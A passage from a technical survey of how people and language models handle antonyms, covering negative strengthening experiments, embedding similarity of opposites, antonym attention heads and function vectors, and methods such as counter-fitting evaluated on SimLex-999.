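| "not short" | 2, one hidden | "tall" | 0 | something weaker than tall |

"Not happy" is about as complicated as "unhappy", so the listener has no reason to look for a different meaning. "Not unhappy" is much more complicated than "happy", so a listener will assume that the speaker had some reason to avoid the simpler word, most likely that the person's mood falls in the uncertain middle. It is harder to say exactly where in the middle it falls. Tessler and Franke (2020) describe an intuition that "not unhappy" suggests a state slightly better than neutral, but add that not everyone shares it.

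The hidden negation in "short" is the most questionable part of this account, since nothing in the word shows it. De Clercq and Vanden Wyngaerd (2018), in *Adjectives and Negation*, defend the idea on other grounds. They also analyse negative adjectives as containing a logical negation, and derive the gap between "tall" and "short" from how a contextual standard interacts with intervals on the scale.

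Vagueness may strengthen the inference from "not tall" to "short" even if the two words have separate thresholds. Suppose a speaker is sure that men above 185 cm are tall and men below 175 cm are not, but is unsure about those in between. If she is careful, she will say "He is not tall" only of men below 175 cm. Ruytenbeek and colleagues observe that people may therefore use "not tall" in much the same conditions as "short", even though the two differ in meaning.

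Negative strengthening does not apply to every adjective. "She is not ecstatic," for example, does not suggest that she is miserable. Horn argued that people usually say this to reject an earlier claim that she was ecstatic, so the listener need not look for any further purpose. The contrast between positive and negative words holds for moderate adjectives such as "happy" but not for stronger ones such as "ecstatic."

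### How people interpret negated adjectives

Ruytenbeek and colleagues tested two predictions drawn from Krifka's account. The first is that people strengthen negated positive adjectives more than negated negative ones. The second is that this difference is greater for pairs such as "happy" and "unhappy", where one word visibly contains a negation, than for pairs such as "tall" and "short".

They first had to decide which member of each pair was positive, so they asked people to judge French sentences instead of relying on the traditional criteria. One test used sentences equivalent to "Jean is not very tall" and "Jean is not very short". Another used exclamations about how surprising it was that Jean had, or lacked, some quality. The two sets of results correlated highly and were compatible with the traditional classifications.

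The first experiment measured the inference indirectly. Participants judged how acceptable they found pairs of sentences like these:

- Paul is not tall. Pierre is short too.
- Paul is not short. Pierre is tall too.

"Too" makes sense here only if the first sentence already describes Paul as having the same quality. Someone who finds the first pair natural has presumably understood "not tall" as "short". The advantage of this method is that researchers don't ask participants what "not tall" means, a question that might make them think about logic more than they would in conversation.

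In the second experiment, participants made the inference explicitly. They read a sentence such as "Paul is not tall" and placed Paul on a continuous scale with "tall" at one end and "short" at the other. A position closer to "short" indicated a stronger inference that Paul is short.

As predicted, participants in both experiments were significantly more likely to strengthen the negation of a positive adjective than that of a negative one, and the asymmetry was greater for the visibly negative pairs. The second result is more useful for choosing between the theories, because politeness could also explain why people strengthen "not happy" more than "not unhappy", but it doesn't obviously explain why a prefix should matter.

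A follow-up study makes the result about prefixes less secure. Ruytenbeek (2020) concluded that word structure affects how acceptable the sentences are but not how strongly people draw the inference. If so, the first experiment of 2017 may partly have measured how awkward phrases like "not unhappy" sound. This would not explain the results of the second experiment, where participants did not judge acceptability.

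The basic asymmetry has better support, though earlier experiments did not always find it. Mazzarella and Gotzner report that Herbert Colston (1999) found it only when the context led people to expect something good. In those contexts, participants rated "It's not exciting" as negatively as "It's boring", while "It's not boring" remained weaker than "It's exciting". Rachel Giora and colleagues (2005) found no asymmetry, but their participants saw sentences such as "Her dress was ugly" and "Her dress was not pretty" together and rated both on one scale. Mazzarella and Gotzner suggest that this may have encouraged people to rate the two differently. That seems plausible, and it means the size of the effect depends on how experimenters ask the question.

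### A requirement for each kind

To respect antonymy, a model has to meet a different requirement for each kind of opposite. Suppose a model reads a story and assigns each statement about it a probability, P, of being true. The first three kinds give these constraints:

- **Complementaries:** P(the fish is alive) + P(the fish is dead) = 1.
- **Gradable antonyms:** P(the soup is hot) + P(the soup is cold) ≤ 1.
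- **Converses:** P(Anna sold the car to Ben) = P(Ben bought the car from Anna).

A model can reasonably assign a probability of 0.3 to a soup being "hot" and 0.3 to it being "cold", because the remaining 0.4 covers soup in between. Assigning 0.3 to both "alive" and "dead" is inconsistent because there is no middle case to account for the remaining 0.4. The constraint on converses is a case of invariance, even though the test replaces a word with its opposite.

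Reversives have no such constraint on events, because Priya may have tied the lace and later untied it. The test has to ask about the resulting state, and the model should say whether the lace is tied based on which of the two she did last.

Negative strengthening adds a weaker expectation. Given only "Priya is not happy", a model should normally infer that she is probably unhappy. The inference from "Priya is not unhappy" to "Priya is happy" should be weaker. Neither inference is certain, and the model should drop the first if the next sentence is "She is not unhappy either".

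A test that expects every opposite to reverse the answer would therefore mark some correct answers wrong, such as that lukewarm soup is neither hot nor cold, and some wrong answers correct, such as that Ben did not buy the car Anna sold him. Negating a word is also not always equivalent to using its opposite. If a classifier gives "The film was good" four stars and "The film was bad" two, it is reasonable to give "The film was not good" two as well, but "The film was not bad" probably deserves about three.

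## Why opposites lie close together in embeddings

"Hot" and "cold" usually have similar embeddings because people use them in much the same contexts. But a model has to tell the two words apart to answer differently about hot soup and cold soup. Schulte im Walde, in *Distinguishing Paradigmatic Semantic Relations*, illustrates the difficulty with sentences such as "The boy loves the cat" and "The boy hates the cat". A program that learns about verbs only from the words around them cannot distinguish "loves" from "hates" using these sentences.

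### A small example

Suppose we count how often "hot", "warm", "cold" and "chair" occur near five other words. These counts are invented:

| | "weather" | "water" | "sweat" | "shiver" | "sit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "warm" | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "cold" | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "chair" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The dot product of "hot" and "cold" is 30 + 64 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 100. Their lengths are √99 and √110, so the cosine is 100/√(99 × 110), or about 0.96. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

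| | "warm" | "cold" | "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| "warm" | | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| "cold" | | | 0.08 |

"Chair" is far from the other three words, as it should be. But "hot" is closer to "cold" than to its near-synonym "warm". People describe both water and weather as hot or cold, and the "water" and "weather" columns contribute 94 of the 100 in the dot product of "hot" and "cold".

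The counts do contain the difference between "hot" and "cold". If we keep only the columns for "sweat" and "shiver", "hot" and "warm" both become (3, 1) and "cold" becomes (1, 3). The cosine is then 1 for "hot" and "warm" but only 0.6 for "hot" and "cold". With all five columns, the larger counts for "weather" and "water" outweigh this difference.

Word2vec produces the same effect, because its training moves both "hot" and "cold" towards words like "water" and "weather".

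People have much less trouble with opposites. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1984 experiment in which Chaffin and Clark asked participants to sort 31 word pairs by the relation between the words. They found contrasts, including antonyms, the easiest relation to distinguish. Distributional measures show almost the reverse pattern. Cao and colleagues report that Shwartz and others (2017) used many such measures to pick out pairs like "robin" and "bird", where one word names a kind of the other. The measures did worst when the other pairs were antonyms.

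Antonyms appear in similar contexts but have different meanings, so some researchers have treated them as a counterexample to the distributional hypothesis. Whether they are one depends on what counts as a similar meaning. On Murphy's account, antonyms share every relevant property except one, so the hypothesis correctly predicts that their contexts will be similar.

### Antonyms in real text

Contexts can link two antonyms in two ways. The words may fit the same gap in different sentences, as "hot" and "cold" both fit "The soup is ___". They may also occur together in one sentence, as in "The tap runs hot and cold".

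Charles and Miller (1989), in *Contexts of antonymous adjectives*, tested how well people could tell apart the contexts of two antonyms. They removed the adjectives from sentences and shorter phrases and had people sort what remained. People rarely confused the two sets of contexts, even though almost any noun that "strong" can describe, "weak" can describe too. Charles and Miller concluded that people do not learn to associate antonyms by noticing that one can replace the other, and proposed that they learn from how often the two words occur in the same sentence.

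The result is less surprising given how much information a whole sentence carries. Most readers can fill the gap in "She blew on the soup because it was too ___" with "hot", but a program that only counts nearby words relies on "soup" and "too", which fit "cold" equally well.

Later studies confirmed that antonyms often appear together. Justeson and Katz (1991) examined 35 familiar pairs of opposite adjectives and 22 other common pairs. They found that the words in a pair appeared in the same sentence more often than expected by chance, and tended to occupy parallel positions. Fellbaum (1995) found much the same for 47 pairs that included nouns and verbs, such as "lose" and "gain".

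In *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013), Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues ran a much larger test that also included synonyms. They took 1,358 pairs of contrasting words from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each pair they made a synonym pair and a random pair that shared one of its words. For example, they matched "agitation" and "calmness" with the synonyms "agitation" and "ferment". They then searched the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, for places where both words of a pair appeared within five words of each other.

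They measured the tendency to occur together by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This is zero if the two words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often.

| Pairs | Average PMI | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | 1.471 | 2.255 |
| Synonyms | 0.412 | 1.110 |
| Random | 0.032 | 0.236 |

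If the logarithm is base 2, as is usual, an average of 1.471 means that a typical contrasting pair occurs together about 2.8 times as often as chance would predict. For synonyms, the figure is 1.3 times.

Frequent co-occurrence does not identify antonyms, though. On average, a word had a higher PMI with 3,559 other words in the corpus than with its contrasting partner. Many of those words were related to the word in some other way, as "hot" is to "water". Because the standard deviations are large, many synonyms also occur together more often than many antonyms.

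Mohammad and colleagues then compared the contexts of the two words in each pair. Contrasting words and synonyms both had more similar contexts than random pairs did, and the contrasting words had the most similar contexts. On this evidence, antonyms are slightly closer together than synonyms on average.

The choice of synonyms may explain some of this result. "Ferment" can mean agitation, but it is often a verb about brewing, so it will appear in different contexts from "agitation" even though the two can be synonyms. Mohammad and colleagues also matched the random words, but not the synonyms, to the contrasting words by frequency. Using only close, common synonyms might have reduced or reversed the difference.

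### Which neighbours separate the two relations

Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum (2013), in *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model*, argued that the usual measures fail because they count the wrong neighbouring words. Nouns should do little to tell opposites apart, since a man can be happy or unhappy. Verbs should be more useful, because an unhappy man cries or moans while a happy one smiles or laughs. The "sweat" and "shiver" columns in the invented table separate opposites in the same way.

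They tested this on German adjectives, using 97 synonym pairs and 97 antonym pairs that people had rated as strong examples. For each adjective, they built separate vectors from the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that appeared within five words of it in a web corpus of about 880 million tokens. A simple classifier then had to separate synonyms from antonyms using only the cosine between each pair's vectors. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

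Vectors built from verbs reached 66.5%. The classifier learned to label a pair as antonyms if its cosine was below 0.1186 and as synonyms otherwise, so synonyms did tend to be closer here. Vectors built from nouns did worst, as the researchers had predicted.

A single cut-off may misclassify some pairs, because one adjective's antonym can have a higher cosine than another adjective's synonym. Scheible and colleagues therefore ran a second test that compared each adjective's synonym with its own antonym. For "süß" ("sweet"), the cosine was 0.94 with "niedlich" ("cute") and 0.18 with "sauer" ("sour"). The best accuracy was 70.6%, again with verbs, in a version that counted only contexts in which both adjectives of a pair described the same nouns. This restriction helps to exclude unrelated senses.

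These results show that some neighbours are more informative than others, so a cosine that lumps all of them together loses information. But the researchers' conclusion that the results refute the claim that antonyms and synonyms have similar distributions is too strong. The classifier still got about three pairs in ten wrong, and the researchers reported the best of several classifiers, similarity measures and window sizes, which tends to inflate the scores.

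Simple counts of nearby words also leave out word order. Phrases such as "from X to Y" and "either X or Y" usually contain opposites. Scheible and colleagues report that Lin and others (2003) used these two patterns to separate 80 synonym pairs from 80 antonym pairs with an F-score (a combined measure of precision and coverage) of 90.5%. But all of those words were common, and a rare pair of opposites may never occur in such a phrase. Schulte im Walde found that the words between two nouns or two adjectives were a better guide to their relation than counts of nearby words, but the result was different for verbs.

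### Five embedding models

Newer embeddings might have solved the problem simply by learning from more text. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared older and newer models on the Stuttgart dataset, a collection of synonym and antonym pairs divided into adjectives, nouns and verbs. He used five sets of embeddings:

- **Word2vec and GloVe**, another older method with fixed vectors, both at 300 numbers per word.
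- **BERT**, using only its fixed input vectors of 768 numbers. Luisto left out words that BERT splits into several tokens, which reduced the vocabulary to 4,783 words.
- **Text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large**, two OpenAI models that produce 1,536 and 3,072 numbers for any text. These covered all 9,405 words in the dataset.

Luisto also made control pairs by randomly matching the words from the antonym pairs with each other, then doing the same with the synonyms. He wanted to check whether words that have antonyms differ from words that have synonyms, regardless of how they are paired.

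When he plotted the cosines, the synonym and antonym pairs had similar distributions, and the two shuffled sets also resembled each other. So we can tell fairly well from the cosine whether two words are related, but not whether they are synonyms or antonyms.

This does not mean that the information is missing. Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, had found the same overlap in four sets of older embeddings. They then trained a classifier on both full vectors of each pair instead of on the cosine. It separated synonyms from antonyms with an accuracy of 65% to 73%, even though the test contained no words from the training pairs. (Training a further transformation of the vectors raised the accuracy to between 75% and 88%.)

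Luisto tried several kinds of classifier. Logistic regression, the simplest, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A shallow neural network can also combine intermediate results in non-linear ways. The table gives the accuracy of both for two ways of dividing the data. In the first, the training and test pairs could share words, but no pair appeared in both sets. In the second, the two sets had no words in common.

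| Embeddings | Logistic regression, words shared | Logistic regression, none shared | Shallow network, words shared | Shallow network, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GloVe | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| BERT | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Text-embedding-3-small | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Text-embedding-3-large | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Logistic regression did no better than guessing with any of the embeddings. The shallow network did better with all of them, and text-embedding-3-large gave the best results.

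### Why the linear rule fails

Logistic regression probably did poorly because of the form of its input, not because the embeddings encode antonymy only in some complicated way. Luisto's main procedure represents a pair by its difference vector, the second embedding minus the first. He describes the input to these classifiers as "raw embedding vectors", but they presumably also received difference vectors, without the projection to two dimensions that he used elsewhere.

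Antonymy has no direction. If "hot" is an antonym of "cold", then "cold" is an antonym of "hot", so the order in which a dataset lists them is arbitrary. But reversing the order changes the difference vector from d to −d. A linear rule with weights w and a constant b labels a pair as antonyms if

w · d + b > 0

For the reversed pair, the score is −w · d + b, so the two scores add up to 2b for any pair of words. If b is positive, at least one of the two scores is positive, and the rule mislabels every synonym pair in at least one order. If b is zero or negative, at least one score is zero or below, and the rule mislabels every antonym pair in at least one order. So with equal numbers of synonym and antonym pairs in random order, no linear rule can exceed 75% accuracy on average.

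Logistic regression will normally do much worse than 75% because it is fitted by minimizing the error on the training pairs. If the training data contain every pair in both orders, w and −w have the same error. The error function is convex, so the midpoint between two sets of weights never has a higher error than the average of their errors. The midpoint between w and −w is zero, so setting every weight to zero gives the lowest error, and the predictions then don't depend on the embeddings. With equal numbers of synonyms and antonyms, the accuracy is 50%.

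If each pair appears only once, in an arbitrary order, the argument holds approximately, and we would expect scores that scatter around 0.5. Luisto's range from 0.47 to 0.52. (A dataset that always listed the positive word first, as in "good" and "bad", would be an exception. A linear rule could then learn to recognise the order.)

Concatenating the two embeddings would not help much, because a linear rule would then add a score for the first word to a score for the second. It could learn that "unhappy" often occurs in antonym pairs, but not how two words relate to each other.

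A shallow network avoids the problem because it can ignore the sign of a difference. For example, one unit can output w · d when it is positive and zero otherwise, while a second does the same for −w · d. Their sum is the absolute value |w · d|, which is the same whichever word comes first. Suppose one number in each embedding measures temperature and is 2 for "hot", 1 for "warm" and −2 for "cold". The absolute difference is 4 for "hot" and "cold" but only 1 for "hot" and "warm", so a threshold of 3 gives the right labels.

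"Big" and "small" do not differ in temperature, so the network needs other units for size. Luisto cites Xie and Zeng (2021), who similarly suggested that antonyms differ on only a few dimensions, which vary from pair to pair. If so, no single direction in the embeddings represents antonymy, although each kind of contrast might still have a simple direction. Logistic regression on difference vectors cannot test whether such directions exist, because it would fail even if one number measured temperature perfectly.

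### Shared words and the projected scores

The shallow network did worse when the training and test sets had no words in common. Suppose the training data label "hot" and "cold" as antonyms, and also "hot" and "freezing". If the test includes "hot" and "chilly", the network can get the answer right partly because "hot" appeared in similar pairs during training. It might do this without having learned anything about contrast that it could apply to "generous" and "stingy".

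For word2vec, removing the shared words reduced the network's accuracy from 0.81 to 0.65, a loss of more than half its advantage over guessing. For text-embedding-3-large, accuracy fell only from 0.91 to 0.85. Luisto reports a similar effect for ICE-NET, a specialised classifier from 2024, which had an F-score of 0.902 on the usual division of the data but 0.789 when no words were shared, using the same kind of embeddings.

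Some of these drops may also come from having less training data, because keeping the two sets of words apart means discarding pairs that link them. Samenko and colleagues lost about a fifth of their pairs this way. But the score without shared words is still the better guide to how a classifier would handle new words.

The 0.85 for text-embedding-3-large is therefore good evidence that its embeddings distinguish many antonyms from synonyms, even though their cosines overlap. It would be more convincing if Luisto had also reported how well the network separated the two sets of shuffled pairs. A high score there would mean that the network was partly recognising the kinds of words that have antonyms. The dataset's yes-or-no labels also miss differences of degree. Luisto notes that "big" and "small" seem more antonymous than "huge" and "small". Ordinary speakers also disagree about which words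 are opposites. When Mohammad and colleagues had about eight people judge each of some 1,500 word pairs, an average of 92% gave the majority answer on whether the words contrasted, but only 78% did on whether they were opposites.

Luisto got his highest scores with UMAP, an algorithm that draws points from a space with many dimensions on a flat map and is designed to keep neighbours together. He applied it to the difference vectors, including those of the shuffled pairs. The points formed a swirl, with synonyms and antonyms mostly in different parts. Classifiers that used positions on this map reached an accuracy of up to 0.97 with no shared words, and even logistic regression scored between 0.72 and 0.91.

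Luisto warns against comparing these scores directly with those of ordinary classifiers. The procedure is transductive, meaning that it places all the test pairs on the map together with the training pairs before labelling any of them. It draws the map without test labels, but it uses the arrangement of the whole test set. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it cannot label one new pair by itself.

The swirl also appeared only under particular conditions. It disappeared when Luisto measured distance by cosine or joined the two embeddings instead of subtracting them, and it was usually less distinct without the shuffled pairs. He found it during a large set of experiments and says it could have been a lucky accident. He thinks this unlikely, because the swirl persisted across different UMAP settings and very different embedding models. That is a reasonable argument that the pattern is real, but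 Luisto has no explanation for it, and without one it is hard to say what the pattern reveals about antonyms.

### How a transformer can compute an opposite

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can identify a word's opposite without relying on the distance between embeddings, because its later layers can change the vectors. Suppose "hot" is (5, 1) and "cold" is (5, −1), where the first number represents the topic of temperature and the second represents polarity. Their cosine similarity is 24/26, or about 0.92, so the vectors are close. But a matrix that keeps the first number and reverses the sign of the second turns each word's vector into the other's.

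Some attention heads seem to work roughly like this. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in a text to another and multiplies it by a fixed matrix on the way. One can look for antonym heads by taking 54 pairs of opposites, putting each of the 108 words through a head's matrix, and checking which of the 108 words ranks highest in the result. In Pythia-1b, an openly available model with about a billion parameters, the best head ranks the listed antonym highest for a little over 60% of the words. Some of the other results aren't real errors. For example, the head gives "soft" as the opposite of "loud" instead of the listed "quiet".

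Most of the 13 small models examined in this way, with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters, seem to have at least one such head. The exceptions are the two smallest Pythia models, whose best heads favour any word from the same category, whether it is a synonym or an antonym. The matrices of the antonym heads also tend to reverse certain directions while leaving their lengths almost unchanged, like the matrix in the invented example. This may be how the heads compute opposites, but manipulating those directions to test this gave no clear result.

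A head's matrix shows what the head would do with a word if it attended to that word, but not whether it ever does. We can test this by replacing the head's output with its average while the model reads a list of pairs such as "true false" and "hot cold". In two of four models, disabling the head with the most antonyms in this way damaged the prediction of the second words more than disabling any other head. Those heads therefore help to complete lists of opposites, but they may not be enough by themselves, and the model may not use them when it reads a film review.

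Another line of research asks how a model recognises that antonyms are wanted. If a prompt contains "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will often continue with "slow", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Learning a task from examples in the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to extract the task from such a prompt as a single vector:

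1. Give the model many prompts that demonstrate the task, and record the average output of each attention head at the end of the prompt.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task and the model is less likely to answer correctly.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
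4. Repeat this for every head, select those with the largest effects, and add up their average outputs.

The sum is called a function vector. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) summarises the earlier work, which found that adding the antonym function vector to the model's internal state can make it produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the vector and observed a different answer, whereas a classifier trained on embeddings only finds a correlation. The vector comes from an average over many word pairs, so it cannot simply contain the answer for a new word, and the rest of the model has to compute that the opposite of "fast" is "slow".

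The heads that supply function vectors are not specific to antonyms. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scored heads by their average effect across 37 language tasks, with 100 prompts for each. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found that some heads that respond to the task reduce the probability of the correct answer. In tests on three Pythia models, a group of heads that lowered the probability of correct answers on one task raised it on the antonym task. A head's effect on one task is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, and it would be misleading to describe these heads as the place where the model stores antonymy. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method that doesn't require selecting heads, because it takes the vector from the model's combined internal state.

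A function vector also shows only that the model can produce an opposite when something prompts it to. A sensitivity test, such as changing "Is the soup hot?" to "Is the soup cold?", instead requires the model to detect the change and compare the new word with the information it has about the soup. The model may never need to produce the word "cold".

The most detailed evidence from a commercial model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these influence one another. In one experiment, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to Anthropic's own summary, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each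 language. The model therefore seems to represent smallness and oppositeness separately, and to share both representations across languages.

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. According to a reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they could swap the operation from antonym to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer, each largely independently of the others. This is stronger evidence than observing which features become active, since a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

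The swap from antonym to synonym needed about four times the activation. The strength required was consistent across languages, which suggests that the features are multilingual. The result still calls for some caution, because such a large artificial change may force an answer through a route the model would not normally use. The experiment also used a familiar adjective and an explicit request for its opposite. It does not establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the oppositeness features when it reads two questions that differ only in "small" and "large", or that larger and more recent models compute opposites in the same way.

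## Methods that separate antonyms from synonyms

Many programs compare words by cosine similarity alone, so several methods are designed to make the cosine distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Most of them need a list of known synonyms and antonyms, which leaves open how they affect words that are not on the list.

### Negative entries in a thesaurus matrix

Yih, Zweig and Platt (2012) built embeddings from a thesaurus instead of from ordinary text. Their method, polarity-inducing latent semantic analysis, starts with a table that has a row for each thesaurus entry and a column for each word. A word gets a positive number in an entry that lists it as a synonym and a negative number in one that lists it as an antonym. In this invented example, every number is 1, −1 or 0:

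| Thesaurus entry | "cheap" | "inexpensive" | "expensive" | "costly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap" | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "expensive" | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is a word's vector. "Cheap" is (1, −1) and "expensive" is (−1, 1), so their cosine is −1. Without the minus signs, both would be (1, 1) and their cosine would be 1.

"Inexpensive" and "costly" share no thesaurus entry, so their cosine is 0. Latent semantic analysis handles such pairs by compressing the table to the few directions that account for most of its content. Here the main direction is (1, −1). Taking the dot product of each column with it gives 2 for "cheap", 1 for "inexpensive", −2 for "expensive" and −1 for "costly". If we keep only this number for each word, the cosine of "inexpensive" and "costly" becomes −1.

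The method assumes that two words with the same opposite are alike. But "young" and "new" are both opposites of "old", so both would get a negative number in the entry for "old", which makes them look like synonyms.

A word missing from the thesaurus has no column in the matrix, so Yih and colleagues estimated vectors for such words from thesaurus words that appear in similar contexts in ordinary text. This can bring back the confusion between antonyms and synonyms.

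### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, adjusted word embeddings that had already been trained. They measured the distance between two vectors as d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w), which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Counter-fitting replaces each word's original vector v with an adjusted vector v′, chosen to minimise the sum of three loss terms.

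- **Antonym repel:** the sum of max(0, δ − d(v′_u, v′_w)) over all listed antonym pairs, with δ = 1. The cost disappears once the two vectors are at right angles.
- **Synonym attract:** the sum of max(0, d(v′_u, v′_w) − γ) over all listed synonym pairs, with γ = 0. The cost disappears only when the two vectors point the same way.
- **Vector space preservation:** the sum of max(0, d(v′_i, v′_j) − d(v_i, v_j)) over every word i and each word j that was originally within a distance of 0.2 from it. The cost rises when former neighbours drift apart.

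Suppose the vector for "cheap" is (1, 0), the vector for "inexpensive" is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for "expensive" is (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, and "cheap" has a cosine of 0.8 with both of the other words. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" are listed as synonyms, and "cheap" and "expensive" as antonyms, but the list does not include the pair "inexpensive" and "expensive".

At the start, the antonym cost is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the synonym cost is 0.2 and the preservation cost is 0, because nothing has moved. The program then moves each vector in the direction that reduces the total cost fastest. For vectors of length 1, the direction that turns u towards w is w − cos(u, w)u. Synonyms move along it and antonyms move the opposite way. With a step size of 0.5, the update is:

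- **"Cheap"** moves towards "inexpensive" by 0.5 × [(0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0)] = (0, 0.3). Moving away from "expensive" adds another (0, 0.3), so the new vector is (1, 0.6).
- **"Inexpensive"** moves towards "cheap" by 0.5 × [(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6)] = (0.18, −0.24), which gives (0.98, 0.36).
- **"Expensive"** moves away from "cheap" by 0.5 × [(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6)] = (0.18, 0.24), which we subtract to get (0.62, −0.84).

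| Pair | On the list? | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap" / "inexpensive" | synonyms | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| "cheap" / "expensive" | antonyms | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "inexpensive" / "expensive" | no | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The unlisted pair, "inexpensive" and "expensive", has not changed yet, but further steps would separate it. The synonym loss reaches zero only when the vectors for "inexpensive" and "cheap" point the same way. If "cheap" is also at right angles to "expensive" by then, "inexpensive" must be too.

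The preservation penalty can also move words that are on no list. If "bargain" started close to "cheap", it will move along with "cheap". An unlisted word with no listed neighbours stays where it was.

As written, the preservation cost would also hold "cheap" and "expensive" together, since they began as neighbours. It includes each pair twice, once for each word, so with the equal weights that Mrkšić and colleagues used, it would outweigh the push between antonyms as soon as they began to separate. The published vectors do separate antonyms, so the software presumably exempts listed antonyms from this cost.

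Mrkšić and colleagues took 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs from WordNet and a database of paraphrases, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The antonym pairs could cover at most about a third of that vocabulary. The counter-fitted vectors still look sensible for common words. For example, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe included "cheaper" and "inexpensive" before counter-fitting, but neither afterwards.

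Counter-fitting pushes the vectors of antonyms toward right angles rather than opposite directions. Cosine similarity therefore can't distinguish an antonym pair that reaches a cosine of 0 from a pair of unrelated words, such as "hot" and "chair".

### SimLex-999

Researchers usually test these methods on *SimLex-999*, a set of 999 word pairs published by Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014). They designed it to measure similarity separately from association, because words such as "coffee" and "cup" are associated but not similar. According to *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017), each participant rated 20 pairs on a scale from 0 to 7, and each pair received about 50 ratings. An embedding's score is the Spearman correlation between its cosines for the pairs and their average ratings. The correlation is 1 if both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the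 rankings are unrelated.

Mrkšić and colleagues write that raters were instructed to consider only similarity. The ratings suggest that they did not count opposites as similar. For example, "north" and "south" ranked at least 500 places lower in the human ratings than in one set of embeddings. A method that pushes antonyms apart should therefore score better almost by design, whether or not antonyms really are dissimilar.

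The table compares counter-fitting with retrofitting, an earlier method that only pulls similar words together. Paragram is a set of embeddings trained on paraphrases.

| Embeddings | Untreated | Retrofitting | Counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Paragram | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Antonyms account for much of the gain. When Mrkšić and colleagues used only WordNet's antonyms, GloVe reached 0.52, compared with 0.46 when they used only synonyms. For Paragram, the antonyms alone produced the full increase to 0.74.

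The average correlation between two raters is 0.67, which many researchers had treated as the highest score a model could meaningfully reach. Mrkšić and colleagues preferred to compare each rater with the average of all raters, which gives 0.78. This comparison is fairer because the embeddings are also scored against the average. By that standard, counter-fitted Paragram still does slightly worse than a typical rater.

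Part of the improvement comes from test pairs that were also on the lists. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 pairs that Paragram had badly misjudged. Counter-fitting corrected eight, including five that were not on the lists, which they took as evidence that the method has useful indirect effects. But none of the five is a clear pair of opposites. Four, such as "polite" and "proper", needed to move closer together, and the fifth is "happiness" and "luck". The three corrected opposites ("sunset" and "sunrise", "north" and "south", "go" and "come") were all on the lists, while "bride" and "groom" remained wrong. This small sample gives little reason to think that counter-fitting separates antonyms it has not been given.

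### Effects on a dialogue system

A better SimLex score is useful only if it helps with some task. Mrkšić and colleagues tried dialogue state tracking, in which a program identifies what a user wants, such as a cheap restaurant that serves Indian food. Their tracker could only match words exactly, so it did not recognise "pricey" as a request for an expensive restaurant. They used embeddings to build a dictionary that treated every word within a certain distance of "expensive" as a synonym. If "cheaper" falls within that distance, the system may recommend the wrong restaurants.

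| Dictionary built from | Restaurants | Tourist information |
|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | 68.6 | 60.5 |
| GloVe | 72.5 | 60.9 |
| GloVe, counter-fitted | 73.4 | 62.8 |
| Paragram | 73.2 | 61.5 |
| Paragram, counter-fitted | 73.5 | 61.9 |

For restaurants, most of the improvement came from using a dictionary of any kind. Counter-fitting added only 0.3 to 1.9 points across the four comparisons. This may be partly because Mrkšić and colleagues chose the best distance cutoff separately for each set of embeddings, so a shorter cutoff could keep some antonyms out of the dictionaries built without counter-fitting.

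They also had the program treat all possible values of one category as antonyms, including "Chinese" and "Indian". These are not opposites in the ordinary sense, but confusing them leads to the same kind of mistake as confusing antonyms. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of separating alternatives that matter to the task, not only antonyms.

### Comparing pairs with other words

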